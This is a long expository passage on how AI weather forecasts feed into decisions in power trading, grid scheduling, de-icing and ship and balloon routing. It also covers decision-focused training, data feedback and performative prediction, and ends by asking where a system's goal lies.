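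Real producers have less freedom than this suggests. According to *Internal hydro- and wind portfolio optimisation in real-time market operations* (2021), they often just bid their expected output, and grid operators' rules in several markets limit deliberate departures from it. Producers can also correct a bid later. *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (2021) models a producer that changes its position whenever a new wind forecast arrives, in a market that stays open until 15 minutes before production.

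A large producer must also account for how its own bid can move the price. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (2025) uses historical bidding curves to simulate what the price would have been after a different bid. This is an interventional prediction, like predicting the effect of warming the air, and it requires more than a record of past prices.

### Forecasting ice in Quebec

In a study with the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, a learned model made weather forecasts more accurate, but no one has yet shown that this saves money. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an emulator from the company Silurian AI on measurements from 2016 to 2023, including data from masts near wind farms and ice sensors near power lines, and tested it on later data. Compared with ECMWF's physics-based forecast, it cut the mean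 absolute error by 15% for temperature, 35% for precipitation and 15% for wind speed. Most of the gain for precipitation came from the original emulator, since fine-tuning reduced that error by only about another 10%.

The fine-tuned model also forecast rime ice, which forms when supercooled droplets freeze onto a power line. Hydro-Québec had no system for forecasting it. Rime ice brought down a line from the Romaine hydroelectric complex in November 2024, and in the test the model's forecasts showed the risk one to three days in advance.

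Bodnar and colleagues connect such a forecast to a decision by comparing the cost of sending a de-icing crew with the damage it would prevent. In their example, a crew costs $50,000, icing causes a loss of $400,000, and a crew sent in time avoids 60% of that loss, or $240,000. Sending the crew is worthwhile if the probability of ice is above $50{,}000/240{,}000$, or about 21%. If the crew needs a helicopter, which adds $75,000, the threshold rises to 52%. At a forecast probability of 40%, it would therefore be worth sending a crew to a line near a road but not to a remote one.

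With the cheaper crew, they calculate an average cost of $51,913 using the forecast and $69,064 using only the historical frequency of ice. They describe the dollar values as illustrative, and the published figures are inconsistent. Ice occurs in 8.7% of cases, so never sending a crew would cost an average of $34,800, which is less than either figure and even less than the $39,055 they give for perfect foresight. At least one published input must differ from the one used in the calculation.

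The savings depend on these numbers, but the reductions in forecast error don't. The study didn't measure what happened when Hydro-Québec sent crews based on the forecasts, and sending them before the ice forms would require a new company procedure.

### How traders and grid forecasters use AI

Speed was an early attraction for traders. Bloomberg's *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded* reported in March 2025 that AIFS could produce a raw forecast in three minutes, while ECMWF's conventional model took 30. The head of InCommodities, a Danish trading firm, said this let the company update its information more often. In November 2025, Google DeepMind released a weather model with additional tools for energy traders, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Latest AI Weather Model Targets Energy Traders*.

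Companies tend to add these forecasts to the ones they already use. Vattenfall's *Why weather expertise matters more than ever* describes how the Swedish utility blends several weather and power models, increasingly with the help of AI. Its team estimates the next day's output, bids that amount, and trades any difference on the same-day market as delivery approaches. When prices fall below zero, it often switches off wind or solar production.

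One obstacle is that the forecasts are too coarse in time. Brenna Schjønberg, Parviero and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based time interpolation of AIFS Ensemble for renewable energy forecasting*, note that the AIFS ensemble advances in six-hour steps, while European power markets set a price for every 15 minutes, so each step spans 24 prices. Solar output can go from nothing to its daily peak within one step, so a trader needs to know what happens in between. The team uses a second AI model to fill in hourly values, but each hourly value still covers four prices.

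Missing variables are another problem. The German company emsys forecasts the output of about a terawatt of wind and solar capacity. *Using AI for Operational Forecast Production* (Rohwer, 2026) reported in June that AI weather models still lacked some of the variables and resolution emsys needs, and that the company was still evaluating how to use them. The company already uses AI to predict when producers will switch off their turbines. On Saturday 13 June 2026, for example, German day-ahead prices fell to about −46 euros per MWh in the early afternoon. On such a day, an accurate wind forecast isn't enough to predict wind power, because output also depends on how producers respond to the price.

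AI ensembles can also do poorly when the wind changes quickly. Collier (2026), in *Using Ensemble AI Models to Better Predict Ramping Events*, tested several on 140 wind farms in Minnesota and Iowa with a total capacity of 17 gigawatts. A ramp was a change in output of at least 15% of that capacity within six hours, and about 100 occurred in 50 days in autumn 2025. Adding the US physics-based ensemble to a blend of 12 conventional forecasts cut the error during ramps by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while adding AIGEFS, the US weather service's AI ensemble, raised it by 2.3 points.

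AIGEFS and another ensemble in the test both use GraphCast, but the other ensemble cut the error by 2.8 points. The two differ in calibration and training penalty, so the result shows a weakness of AIGEFS rather than of emulators in general. Collier also notes that 50 days in one season are too few for a firm conclusion.

### What is a better forecast worth?

There is little measured evidence that AI weather models lead to better decisions. In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) observe that most comparisons of AI and physics-based models assess only the accuracy of the weather forecasts. Most of the studies that do examine decisions simulate them.

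Raeth and Ludwig simulated three kinds of decision using forecasts for 2021 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and ArchesWeatherGen, an emulator that generates many possible forecasts. One was how much wind power to promise under different shortfall penalties. Costs were nearly the same with either model, though slightly lower with ArchesWeatherGen. Another was whether to protect crops from frost 15 days ahead. There, ArchesWeatherGen's costs were up to 15% lower for hardy crops but up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

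They invented these cost functions because they found no explicit ones for weather decisions, and they suggest that companies may keep theirs secret. They also checked each model against a different weather record, which makes the small differences harder to interpret.

An ensemble of forecasts seems to help more users than a single forecast. *Relative economic value* compares the savings from using a forecast with the savings from perfect foresight. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually warm weather one day ahead had value only if protection cost between 6% and 56% of the loss it would prevent. An ensemble had value if protection cost between 1% and 71% of that loss, because each user could choose the probability at which to act.

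*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses AI forecasts to decide when to send crews to repair storm damage. The forecasts' peak value falls from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead, on a scale where 1 represents perfect foresight. The paper estimates that committing crews three days ahead instead of five is worth $21.7 million. This dollar estimate further assumes that early deployment makes repairs 25% faster and that each MWh of lost electricity costs $1,000.

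Companies could provide stronger evidence of how much a forecast adds to revenue. In *From "Relying on the Weather" to "Trading by the Day"*, Lu (2026) quotes a manager at Envision, a Chinese energy company, who says that more than half of the storage stations using its AI system in western Inner Mongolia rank in the top ten for revenue. That ranking doesn't show what the same stations would have earned with another forecast. A fairer test would record the bids that two forecasts would produce and calculate what each bid would have earned at the actual prices. This should work for a small producer, whose bids hardly affect the price, but the data aren't always available to outsiders. Ea Energianalyse's *IEA Task 36 Value of Forecast* (2022) left same-day trading out of its analysis partly because usable price data were hard to find.

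Even a proven trading profit from a better forecast might not equal the benefit to the grid. Malte Rieck, a forecaster at Vattenfall, says his team wants to be "more accurate than the market". If every trader bought the same improved forecast, that advantage would disappear, but the grid would still need less balancing power, which is expensive.

### Who chooses the objective?

Each step from the forecast to the decision has its own objective, and different people set it:

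| Step | What the objective scores | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Agreement with past weather | Model developers |
| Power and demand forecast | Agreement with past output and electricity use | Forecasting companies and utilities |
| Plant schedule and reserves | Cost, including penalties for unmet demand | Grid operators and regulators |
| Market bid | Profit, often with a penalty for risk | Trading companies, under market rules |
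| Crew dispatch | Crew costs and avoided damage | Utilities |

The weather emulator is trained on the first of these and needs no information about the others. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) also tests an exception, in which a power forecaster is trained on the cost of the schedule its forecasts lead to. In that study, a shortage costs 16 times as much as a surplus, so the schedule is based on less wind than the average forecast predicts.

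People who set market penalties or trading limits can change how much power a wind farm promises, even if they never see a weather forecast. If a regulator raises the penalty for shortfalls, producers will promise less power for the same expected wind. A trading company can have a similar effect by lowering its traders' daily loss limit. As markets move to shorter intervals, companies have more reason to let software submit the bids, and a badly chosen penalty can then affect thousands of trades before anyone reviews it.

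## How do forecasts steer ships, aircraft and balloons?

Each leg of a ship's route determines when and where the ship meets the next stretch of weather, so the route has to be planned as a whole. Routing software uses a forecast to score possible routes by fuel, time, risk or some mix of these, and searches for the best one. When a new forecast arrives, the software can repeat the search from the ship's current position.

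Suppose a direct route takes 21 hours through rough seas, and a detour through calm water takes 23. Each hour at sea costs $5,000, and the rough seas bring a 5% chance of $1 million in damage. The expected cost is $155,000 for the direct route and $115,000 for the detour. Software that counted only time would still choose the direct route. If a new forecast cut the chance of damage to less than 1% before the ship turned onto the detour, the direct route would have the lower expected cost.

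### Fast routes and dangerous waves

*SWR-Viz* (Hazarika, Lupin-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) connects a learned wave forecast to the existing routing program SIMROUTE. The forecasting network predicts the height, direction and period of waves in one region. It has 2.8 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GraphCast, and was trained on 27 years of wave reanalysis. A ship could run it on board, which would help where a poor connection delays outside forecasts.

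SIMROUTE looks for the fastest route with A\*, a standard search algorithm that needs no gradients. A\* builds routes leg by leg and ranks each unfinished route by the hours sailed so far plus an optimistic estimate of the hours remaining. If an unfinished route has taken 12 hours and needs at least 10 more, the program can drop it after finding a complete route of 21 hours.

The search minimizes only sailing time. The system then calculates fuel use, emissions and safety for people to weigh. If they dislike the result, they can draw a zone on the map for the ship to avoid, run the search again and compare up to five alternatives.

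Hazarika and colleagues tested the system on the route from Tokyo to Hakodate in northern Japan. The table gives averages over ten simulated voyages in January 2022. A safety event here means conditions in which a ship could surf out of control on a following wave or start to roll violently.

| Wave data | Sailing time | Fuel | Safety events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | 19.69 hours | 57.30 tonnes | 55% |
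| Learned forecast, uncorrected | 19.76 hours | 58.97 tonnes | 17% |
| Learned forecast, corrected every 12 hours | 19.72 hours | 57.43 tonnes | 49% |
| Learned forecast, corrected every 3 hours | 19.69 hours | 57.31 tonnes | 55% |

The uncorrected forecast gave almost the same sailing time but less than a third as many safety events. A route only two miles longer is unlikely to have been that much safer. More likely, the system calculated safety from the forecast waves, and those waves were too mild. If so, a captain would have seen a reasonable route with most of the warnings missing. Correcting the forecast with wave data for 20% of the area fixed this, though real observations at sea may be sparser and noisier than the test data.

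These results show that a corrected forecast leads to nearly the same voyage as the reanalysis, but they don't measure how much fuel the system saves. Shipping experts told the team that savings over a whole long voyage are usually insignificant, although they could find savings of 8 to 10% on particular segments.

Airlines can plan flights with the same kind of search, using wind in place of waves. A jet flying at an airspeed of 900 km per hour needs 6.25 hours to cover 5,000 km against a headwind of 100 km per hour. A 5,300 km detour through still air takes about 5.9 hours, so the longer path is faster.

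### Steering by altitude

A balloon drifts with the wind, so it can steer only by rising or sinking to a layer where the wind blows differently. The company WindBorne Systems uses a learned forecast to choose the layers, and its balloons' measurements feed into later forecasts.

WindBorne (2024) describes how the company steers its balloons. The flight control team sets an objective, such as reaching a destination or sampling a storm. Planning software simulates flights through the winds predicted by WeatherMesh, the company's weather emulator, and picks the best altitudes. It sends the plan by satellite to the balloon, where a small computer vents gas to descend or drops sand to climb. The software updates the plan as the weather or the instructions change, and people can intervene at any time. Comparing simulated flights requires only the forecast winds, not gradients through WeatherMesh.

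Suppose the target is 240 km east and 80 km north of a balloon. In the lower of two layers, the forecast wind would carry it east at 40 km per hour. In the upper layer, the wind would carry it north at 20 km per hour. Leaving out the time needed to climb, the software might compare three ten-hour flights:

| Plan | Final position | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low for 10 hours | 400 km east | 179 km |
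| Stay high for 10 hours | 200 km north | 268 km |
| 6 hours low, then 4 hours high | 240 km east, 80 km north | 0 km |

The third plan is best. But if the upper wind blows at only 10 km per hour, the balloon will be 40 km short after ten hours. The software can detect this forecast error from the balloon's drift soon after it climbs, and correct the plan by keeping the balloon in the upper layer for eight hours instead of four. If the team moves the target to a point due east, the best plan is to stay low.

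Each manoeuvre also uses up supplies. Reversing a balloon's vertical direction takes 30 to 40 grams of lift, according to *Skysail* (Adamkiewicz and Sushko, 2026), and a balloon carrying about a kilogram of sand can make around 30 ascents. A plan that zigzags between layers could reach the same target as one with fewer manoeuvres but would shorten the flight. To get around this limit, Adamkiewicz and Sushko, who work at WindBorne, tested a small wing that hangs 450 metres below the balloon and uses the difference in wind between the two heights to pull the balloon up or down. In one 43-hour stretch, a balloon with such a wing travelled 53 km vertically without dropping sand or venting gas.

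Rain and ice also force a balloon to drop sand, because they weigh it down. *WindBorne Atlas* (Hutchinson, 2026) shows a flight from January 2025 on which the balloon did not descend to take measurements because the company expected clouds and precipitation. A wrong forecast could therefore make a balloon skip air that it could have measured safely.

Not all of these forecasts came from WeatherMesh. WindBorne (2024) reported in May that WeatherMesh had replaced physics-based forecasts for navigation, and claimed that it was more accurate than GraphCast and ECMWF's ensemble. But Spisak, Riedel and colleagues (2026), in *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons*, write that the company long used GFS, the US physics-based model, to predict where conditions would be dangerous, and switched to WeatherMesh for this more recently. The company had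 also been flying steerable balloons since 2019, before it announced WeatherMesh in February 2024. Steering the balloons therefore doesn't require a learned forecast, although a fast model makes frequent replanning easier.

### From balloon to forecast

A balloon moves with the air, so tracking its drift by satellite also measures the wind. It records temperature, humidity and pressure as well, and the data usually reach users within 15 minutes. The fleet grew from an average of 90 balloons aloft in December 2025 (Spisak and colleagues) to more than 600 in June 2026 (Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Impact of WindBorne Balloons on the February 2026 AR*). According to Hutchinson, it produces about 30,000 vertical profiles a month, of which NOAA receives about 3,300 in real time. NOAA began using the balloon data in GFS in summer 2025. When it reran past forecasts with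 these data, errors in the large-scale pressure pattern four to seven days ahead fell by 1 to 3%, and errors in the tracks of tropical cyclones fell by up to 18%.

WeatherMesh also assimilates the data. Burg and colleagues tested how much this improved its forecasts of a blizzard that hit the northeastern United States in February 2026. Balloons, coordinated with the same AR Recon programme that sends out research aircraft, had measured a disturbance over the northern Rockies that later helped the storm form. Withholding the balloon data changed WeatherMesh's average forecast of the storm's track by no more than 10 to 20 km. In one set of 50 forecasts, adding the data made more of them worse than better, judged against ERA5. That comparison is somewhat biased against the balloon data because ERA5 doesn't use it, but it gives little reason to think the data greatly improved this forecast.

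Steering has limits even with a large fleet. Five days before the blizzard, few balloons were in the areas to which the forecast was most sensitive. The planning software can choose only among the winds near each balloon, and reaching a distant area may take days.

### Into the eye of a typhoon

People still do much of the planning on difficult missions. *Landing a WindBorne Balloon in the Eye of Typhoon Dolphin* (Burg, 2026) describes how WindBorne guided a balloon launched from Hawaii into the storm's eye after several failed attempts. The team kept it above 20 km, where fast winds from the east carried it towards the typhoon, and lowered it by a few kilometres to slow it down or move it south or east.

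Finally, the team had to decide when and how fast the balloon should descend. Global models were too coarse for this, so they used HAFS-A, NOAA's physics-based hurricane model, which has a resolution of about 3 km near the storm. They compared it with satellite observations and allowed for its errors. The balloon came within about 8 metres of the sea and measured a pressure of 929 hectopascals. It circled the eye three times before drifting into the surrounding wall of cloud, where it recorded sustained winds of 155 miles per hour and then stopped transmitting.

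Winds near the sea surface offer the most direct route into a storm because they flow towards the eye, but a balloon travelling there would meet heavy rain. On other missions, WindBorne found a thin layer 8 to 10 km up where much drier air also moves inward. A search that scored routes only by distance from the eye might send the balloon along the surface, so the planner also has to account for the risk of losing the balloon.

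A planner can also fail to account for danger to other people. In October 2025, a WindBorne balloon collided with United Airlines flight 1093. The aircraft diverted and landed safely, and the company's chief executive called it the first such collision in nearly 5,000 launches, The Spokesman-Review reported. On 20 October, WindBorne changed its software to limit the time that balloons spend between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, where many airliners cruise. It then began adding live aircraft positions to the planning data. WindBorne later reported that its software to detect possible collisions was running, while software to avoid them automatically was still being tested. None of these changes required retraining WeatherMesh, because the problem was in what the planner took into account, not in the wind forecast.

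### A controller that learned its objective

Balloons from Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carried internet equipment and had to stay near the people they served. They sank by pumping in outside air and rose by releasing it, so changing altitude used battery power rather than dropping sand.

Loon and Google trained a neural network to control the balloons by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to higher reward. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that training used tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. During a real flight, the network chose each action with one quick calculation, and a separate safety layer checked that the balloon stayed within limits. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the controller called Perciatelli44 kept a group of balloons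 within 50 km of a target more often than Loon's hand-designed controller did, and used less power.

The reward partly explains how the learned controller, Perciatelli44, flew. A balloon earned full reward anywhere within 50 km of the ground station, and less if it left that circle or used power badly. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows Perciatelli44 staying near the edge of the circle, where it could remain in range for longer. The hand-designed controller headed for the centre, which earned nothing extra, and often overshot.

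WindBorne and Loon both used wind forecasts to steer balloons, but they applied their objectives at different stages. WindBorne's planner scores possible flights against the current objective, whereas Loon used a reward to train its controller before the flight. Loon could move the target without retraining, because the controller received the balloon's position relative to the target. It could also change the safety layer separately. To accept more time out of range in order to save power, however, Loon would normally have had to retrain the controller with a different reward. Neither company used its steering objective to train the weather model that supplied the forecast.

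Planning during the flight can also work better, at least in simulation. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, gave Loon's task to a planner that uses gradients. It searches for 240 altitude commands covering the next 12 hours, carries out the first 72 minutes' worth and plans again. At each time step, the cost is

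$$c = x^2 + y^2 + 50^2\,p$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the balloon's distances in kilometres east and north of the station, and $p$ rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as the battery charge falls past 10%. A nearly empty battery therefore adds about the same penalty as being 50 km away. The planner doesn't count time inside the circle directly because that score jumps between 0 and 1 at the edge and has no useful gradient.

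The search can't change the wind. Its gradients go through the balloon's simulated motion and a map of the winds, not through a weather emulator. They measure, for instance, how climbing now would change the balloon's distance from the station tonight.

In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, this planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Perciatelli44, though both used the same wind information. The planner also scored higher on Perciatelli44's reward, so a difference in objectives doesn't explain the result. It took 0.13 seconds to choose each action, over 100 times as long as Perciatelli44, but this hardly matters for a slow-moving balloon.

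Planning 24 hours ahead worked less well than planning 12 hours ahead, perhaps because the planner assumed that the winds would stay the same throughout. The planner also treated its wind estimate as certain. Once forecast errors grew to about three times their usual size, Perciatelli44 did better than the planner, because the planner was choosing routes that depended on winds that weren't there.

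## Can the surrounding objective get into the predictor itself?

In nearly all the systems described so far, the weather model was trained only for accuracy, and someone else's planner or trading software supplied the objective later. That separation can break down in three ways. Developers can train a forecaster on the cost of the decisions made from its forecasts. A planner can choose the data used to train later models. People can also react to a forecast and so change the outcome it was meant to predict. Researchers have trained small forecasters of wind, solar power and electricity demand on decision costs, but there is little evidence so far that any of these three processes has biased a global weather model towards some outcomes over others.

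### Training on the cost of a decision

Training a forecaster on the cost of decisions is called decision-focused learning. Xu and Teng (2026), in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, describe it as a problem with two levels, which in simplified form is

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average of } \ell\big(z^*(\hat y),\, y\big), \qquad \hat y = f_\theta(x), \qquad z^*(\hat y) = \arg\min_z\, c(z, \hat y)$$

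The forecaster $f$, with weights $\theta$, turns inputs $x$, such as recent weather and the date, into a forecast $\hat y$ of tomorrow's demand. Scheduling software then finds the plan $z^*$ that would cost least if the forecast were right. The outer level scores that plan against the actual demand $y$, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the average cost. The gradient has three factors:

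$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{dz^*}{d\hat y}\cdot\frac{d\hat y}{d\theta}$$

The middle factor, how much the best plan changes when the forecast changes slightly, is the hard one to compute. There is usually no formula for the best plan, but the program can find this factor because the slope of the cost is zero at its minimum. Suppose running a plant at level $z$ costs $z^2$, and missing the forecast demand costs $(\hat y - z)^2$. At the best level, the slope $2z - 2(\hat y - z)$ is zero, so $z$ is half of $\hat y$, and one more unit of forecast demand raises $z$ by half a unit. If the plant is already at its limit, a small change in the forecast doesn't change the plan, so the middle factor is zero and that day has no effect on the weights.

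For a real grid, the program has to solve and differentiate a problem with thousands of variables for every training day. Xu and Teng did this for a standard 118-node test grid, planning 24 hours at a time, and cut each pass through the training data from 38.7 to 10.8 minutes. Their neural network forecasts demand, wind power and solar power, not the weather.

### Why a biased forecast can be cheaper

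Suppose a wind farm will produce either 40 or 60 megawatt-hours (MWh), with equal probability, and the grid operator schedules exactly the amount in the forecast. Each missing MWh costs $80 and each surplus MWh costs $5. Training on squared error gives a forecast of 50 and an average cost of $425. Each MWh cut from that forecast, down to 40, saves an average of $40 on shortages and adds only $2.50 in surplus costs. Training on cost therefore gives a forecast of 40, which reduces the average cost to $50 but doubles the mean squared error.

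If the forecast listed both possibilities, the scheduling software could choose 40 itself. A single number can't show the risk, so training builds the operator's costs into the forecast instead. People sometimes do the same by hand. Xu and Teng note that California's grid operators may deliberately adjust demand forecasts to have more capacity available for rapid changes in output.

*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* compares the two kinds of training on real European data, with about 7,500 test hours for each grid. On a grid of four German areas, costs were 2.82% lower with the forecaster trained on cost, even though its energy score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, was 18.5% worse. On a grid of nine countries, costs were 3.31% lower, and 5.19% lower when the simulation doubled renewable output.

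Some of this saving may come from compensating for a crude scheduling rule. The operator in the simulation always scheduled one predicted standard deviation less than the predicted average. Unlike training on accuracy, training on cost could adjust the forecast to make up for a badly chosen margin. An accurate forecast with a better rule might save some of the same money.

Cost-based training also lost some accuracy without reducing costs. When the study added an increasing reward for accuracy, the energy score improved by 12% while costs changed by less than 0.1%. This was a single training run, but it suggests that much of the inaccuracy came from drift in parts of the forecast that hardly affected the schedule.

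In *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic schedule, in which the operator buys reserves a day ahead and adjusts the plants once actual demand is known. They used 2022 data from southern China to train models that generate demand scenarios, and tested the models on 2023 data in a 14-node network. Training on cost saved 0.80% to 2.02%, depending on the type of model. Even the cheapest result cost 12% more than a schedule made with perfect foresight, so most of the cost of uncertainty remained.

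The benefit also depends on how easily the operator can correct a mistake. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) calls its forecasters "statistically inferior yet economically superior", but finds only a modest benefit when a small local grid can buy as much outside power as it needs. The benefit becomes substantial when the grid's connection limits how much it can buy.

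### When the truth is also the cheapest forecast

Decision-focused learning doesn't always reward bias. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, point out that if a forecast gives the true probabilities and the user acts on them optimally, no other forecast can lower the expected cost. Bias helps only when the forecast leaves something out, the model is imperfect or the decision rule is crude.

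However, many wrong forecasts can be just as cheap as the true one. In the earlier de-icing example, probabilities of 25% and 95% both lead the utility to send a crew to a line near a road, so they result in the same cost. Raeth and Ludwig therefore combine the two scores:

$$L = (1-w)\,\text{energy score} + w\,\text{decision cost}$$

With $w = 1$, the forecast probabilities in their artificial test became badly distorted, although the decisions stayed good.

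They also forecast the wind six hours ahead at an offshore site in Norway, where turbines shut down in very strong winds and a company that has promised full output faces a large penalty. With $w = 0.9$, costs fell by 11% and the energy score improved by 12% on occasions with very strong winds. These gains are partly an effect of choosing the cases by their outcome, since a model that predicted stronger winds everywhere would also look better on the days when strong winds came. They are therefore weaker evidence that the model used its limited capacity better. Over all days, the cost hardly changed. In a test on frost in Berlin, the energy score got worse and the cost again hardly changed.

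These were small networks for single locations. Each network also needs its own cost function, so a wind farm and a farmer would need different models. Raeth and Ludwig leave large weather models to future work.

### How close have global weather models come?

Developers of global models have started to adapt them to users, mostly by changing what the models predict. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEM-2, a global model from the company Salient. GEM-2 directly forecasts quantities that people act on, such as the day's lowest temperature, much as the model of Bodnar and colleagues forecasts rime ice. The lowest temperature in a few snapshots would usually be higher than the day's true minimum. But GEM-2 is still trained for accuracy, and the team says that it does not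 directly optimize users' benefits.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward, but that reward can also be a measure of accuracy. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) rewards a model for putting rain within about 25 km of the right place and for predicting light and heavy rain about as often as they occur.

WeatherCraft comes closest to being a global weather model trained for its downstream uses. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) first train it to generate many possible forecasts, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score on "downstream task rewards". Reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients through the program that calculates the reward, so in principle the reward could be an electricity bill. They report better forecasts of lasting temperature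 extremes on land and of extreme heat in the ocean, but they report no savings from better decisions.

| Work | Model it trains | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* | Renewable power forecaster | Low scheduling cost |
| Zhou and colleagues | Generator of demand scenarios | Low scheduling cost |
| Raeth and Ludwig | Wind or temperature forecaster for one location | Accuracy and low decision cost |
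| Rauba and colleagues | Global weather model | Accuracy, including for quantities people act on |
| Li and colleagues | Global weather model | Accuracy, then scores on chosen tasks |

### Choosing what later models learn

An objective can also influence a model through its training data. Research flights and steerable balloons measure the atmosphere where a planner sends them, and their readings can enter the archives used to train later emulators.

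Suppose an emulator forecasts cloud where the air is clear as often as it forecasts clear air where there is cloud. A planner designed to keep its balloons dry lets them descend only where the forecast is clear, so their measurements will reveal the missed clouds but never the false alarms. If developers retrain the emulator on these measurements alone, it will forecast cloud too often, and the balloons will descend even less. The emulator's errors would then partly serve the goal of keeping the balloons dry, even though nobody gave it that goal.

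This effect is probably small in a global archive, because satellites observe much of the same air. Emulators that learn only from ERA5 can't have picked up a bias from WindBorne's flights, because ERA5 leaves out their data. The balloon studies described earlier didn't measure any effect on later training.

Researchers have optimized training data for climate emulators, though using simulations rather than measurements. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) searches for the greenhouse gas emissions scenarios that are most useful to simulate. An inner optimization trains a small network to predict temperatures from emissions, and an outer one changes the training scenarios to reduce the network's error on a fixed test set. The outer objective is still accuracy, but if it were the quality of a decision instead, that objective could shape the network without appearing in the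 network's own training loss.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if enough drivers follow a forecast of the fastest route, that route becomes congested. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the current mathematical framework in 2020. Ordinary training measures average error on data from a fixed source $D$. In their framework, the source is $D(\theta)$ because the outcomes depend on the model in use.

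Electricity demand can behave this way. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011) models a market in which the operator sets the price from predicted demand and customers then respond to the price. Suppose demand is 150 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 120 leads to a high price and a demand of 90. If the operator uses 90 as the next forecast, demand rises to 105, then falls to 97.5, and settles at 100. With more responsive customers, demand might be 250 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 100 would still be correct, but starting from 120, demand would swing to 70, then 145, then 32.5.

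Some forecasts influence the events they predict, so scoring them for accuracy can reward a forecaster for changing the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this as a true probability that moves part of the way towards the published one. Suppose the chance of a fuel shortage is 60%, and panic buying moves it halfway to any published forecast. A forecast of 60% leaves the chance at 60%, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80%, and it scores better, with an expected error of 0.20, because it makes the shortage more likely.

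Whether a model learns this trick depends on how training uses the data. A model trained on a fixed archive can't learn it, because forecasts can't change recorded outcomes. Consequence-invariant training extends this principle. Retraining on each new set of outcomes would settle at 60% in this example, since each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed. But a developer who tried publishing different forecasts and kept the one with the lowest error would end up at 100%.

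### Why weather is different, for now

According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern distinguished natural events from social ones in 1928, arguing that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Tomorrow's wind, by contrast, will be the same whatever forecasters publish. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target "forecast-invariant" if its probabilities, given the action people take, don't depend on the forecast. Tomorrow's wind meets this condition whatever people do, so predicting it is unusually easy to separate from influencing it.

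The separation holds only for the weather itself. Forecasts affect wind power when producers switch off turbines because of low prices, and they affect storm damage when people evacuate. Over decades, forecasts may affect even the weather, because climate forecasts influence emissions policies, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) observes.

If devices could steer storms, the weather would no longer be independent of the forecast. Suppose ten similar hurricanes would all strike a city, forecasters predict each landfall, and operators steer eight of them away. The archive would then contain two landfalls in ten. An emulator trained on this archive without a record of the interventions would give the next such storm a 20% chance of landfall. The operators might then leave it alone, and it would hit the city. Forecasters could avoid this by issuing two forecasts,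 one with intervention and one without. The outcome under each action would again be independent of the forecast, but training such a model would require records of both cases.

People can already control the climate inside buildings. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Neural Network-Constrained Optimization*, Favaro, Toubeau and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict temperatures in a simulated five-zone office in Denver. Planning software used the predictions to set the thermostats, which changed the temperatures the network was predicting. The training program tried many slightly different sets of weights, ran the simulated building with each, and favoured those that led to lower energy costs and more comfortable rooms. The team reports lower costs than with a network trained only on past data. The training score here depends on the effects of the predictions, which isn't possible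 for GraphCast.

### Does a useful bias amount to a goal?

A forecaster can learn from decision costs without choosing between options. In the wind farm example, training on cost taught the forecaster to predict 40 MWh. If the two penalties were swapped, it would still predict 40 for the same weather. That forecast would cost $800 on average, while a forecast of 60 would cost $50. Scheduling software given the new penalties and the farm's two possible outputs would change its plan immediately. An engineer could also get 40 by subtracting 10 from an accurate forecast of 50, and nobody would say the subtraction has a goal.

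This argument is weaker when the forecast directly determines the action. Loon's balloon controller didn't compare plans during the flight either, yet its output set the balloon's altitude. If an operator schedules exactly what the forecast contains, the forecaster likewise sets the schedule. Developers could also train the forecaster on many combinations of penalties and give it the current ones as an input. Its forecast would then move from 40 to 60 when the penalties changed, much as a planner's choice would.

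## Which part of the system has the goal?

A forecaster whose output shifts whenever the penalties change behaves much as if it were trying to keep the penalties low. Whether it has a goal depends on how we define a goal, and researchers who study AI agents have proposed several tests. They also disagree about where to look for it.

### Four answers

WindBorne's balloons are a useful case because the flight team, the planning software, the WeatherMesh emulator and the balloon each do a separate job.

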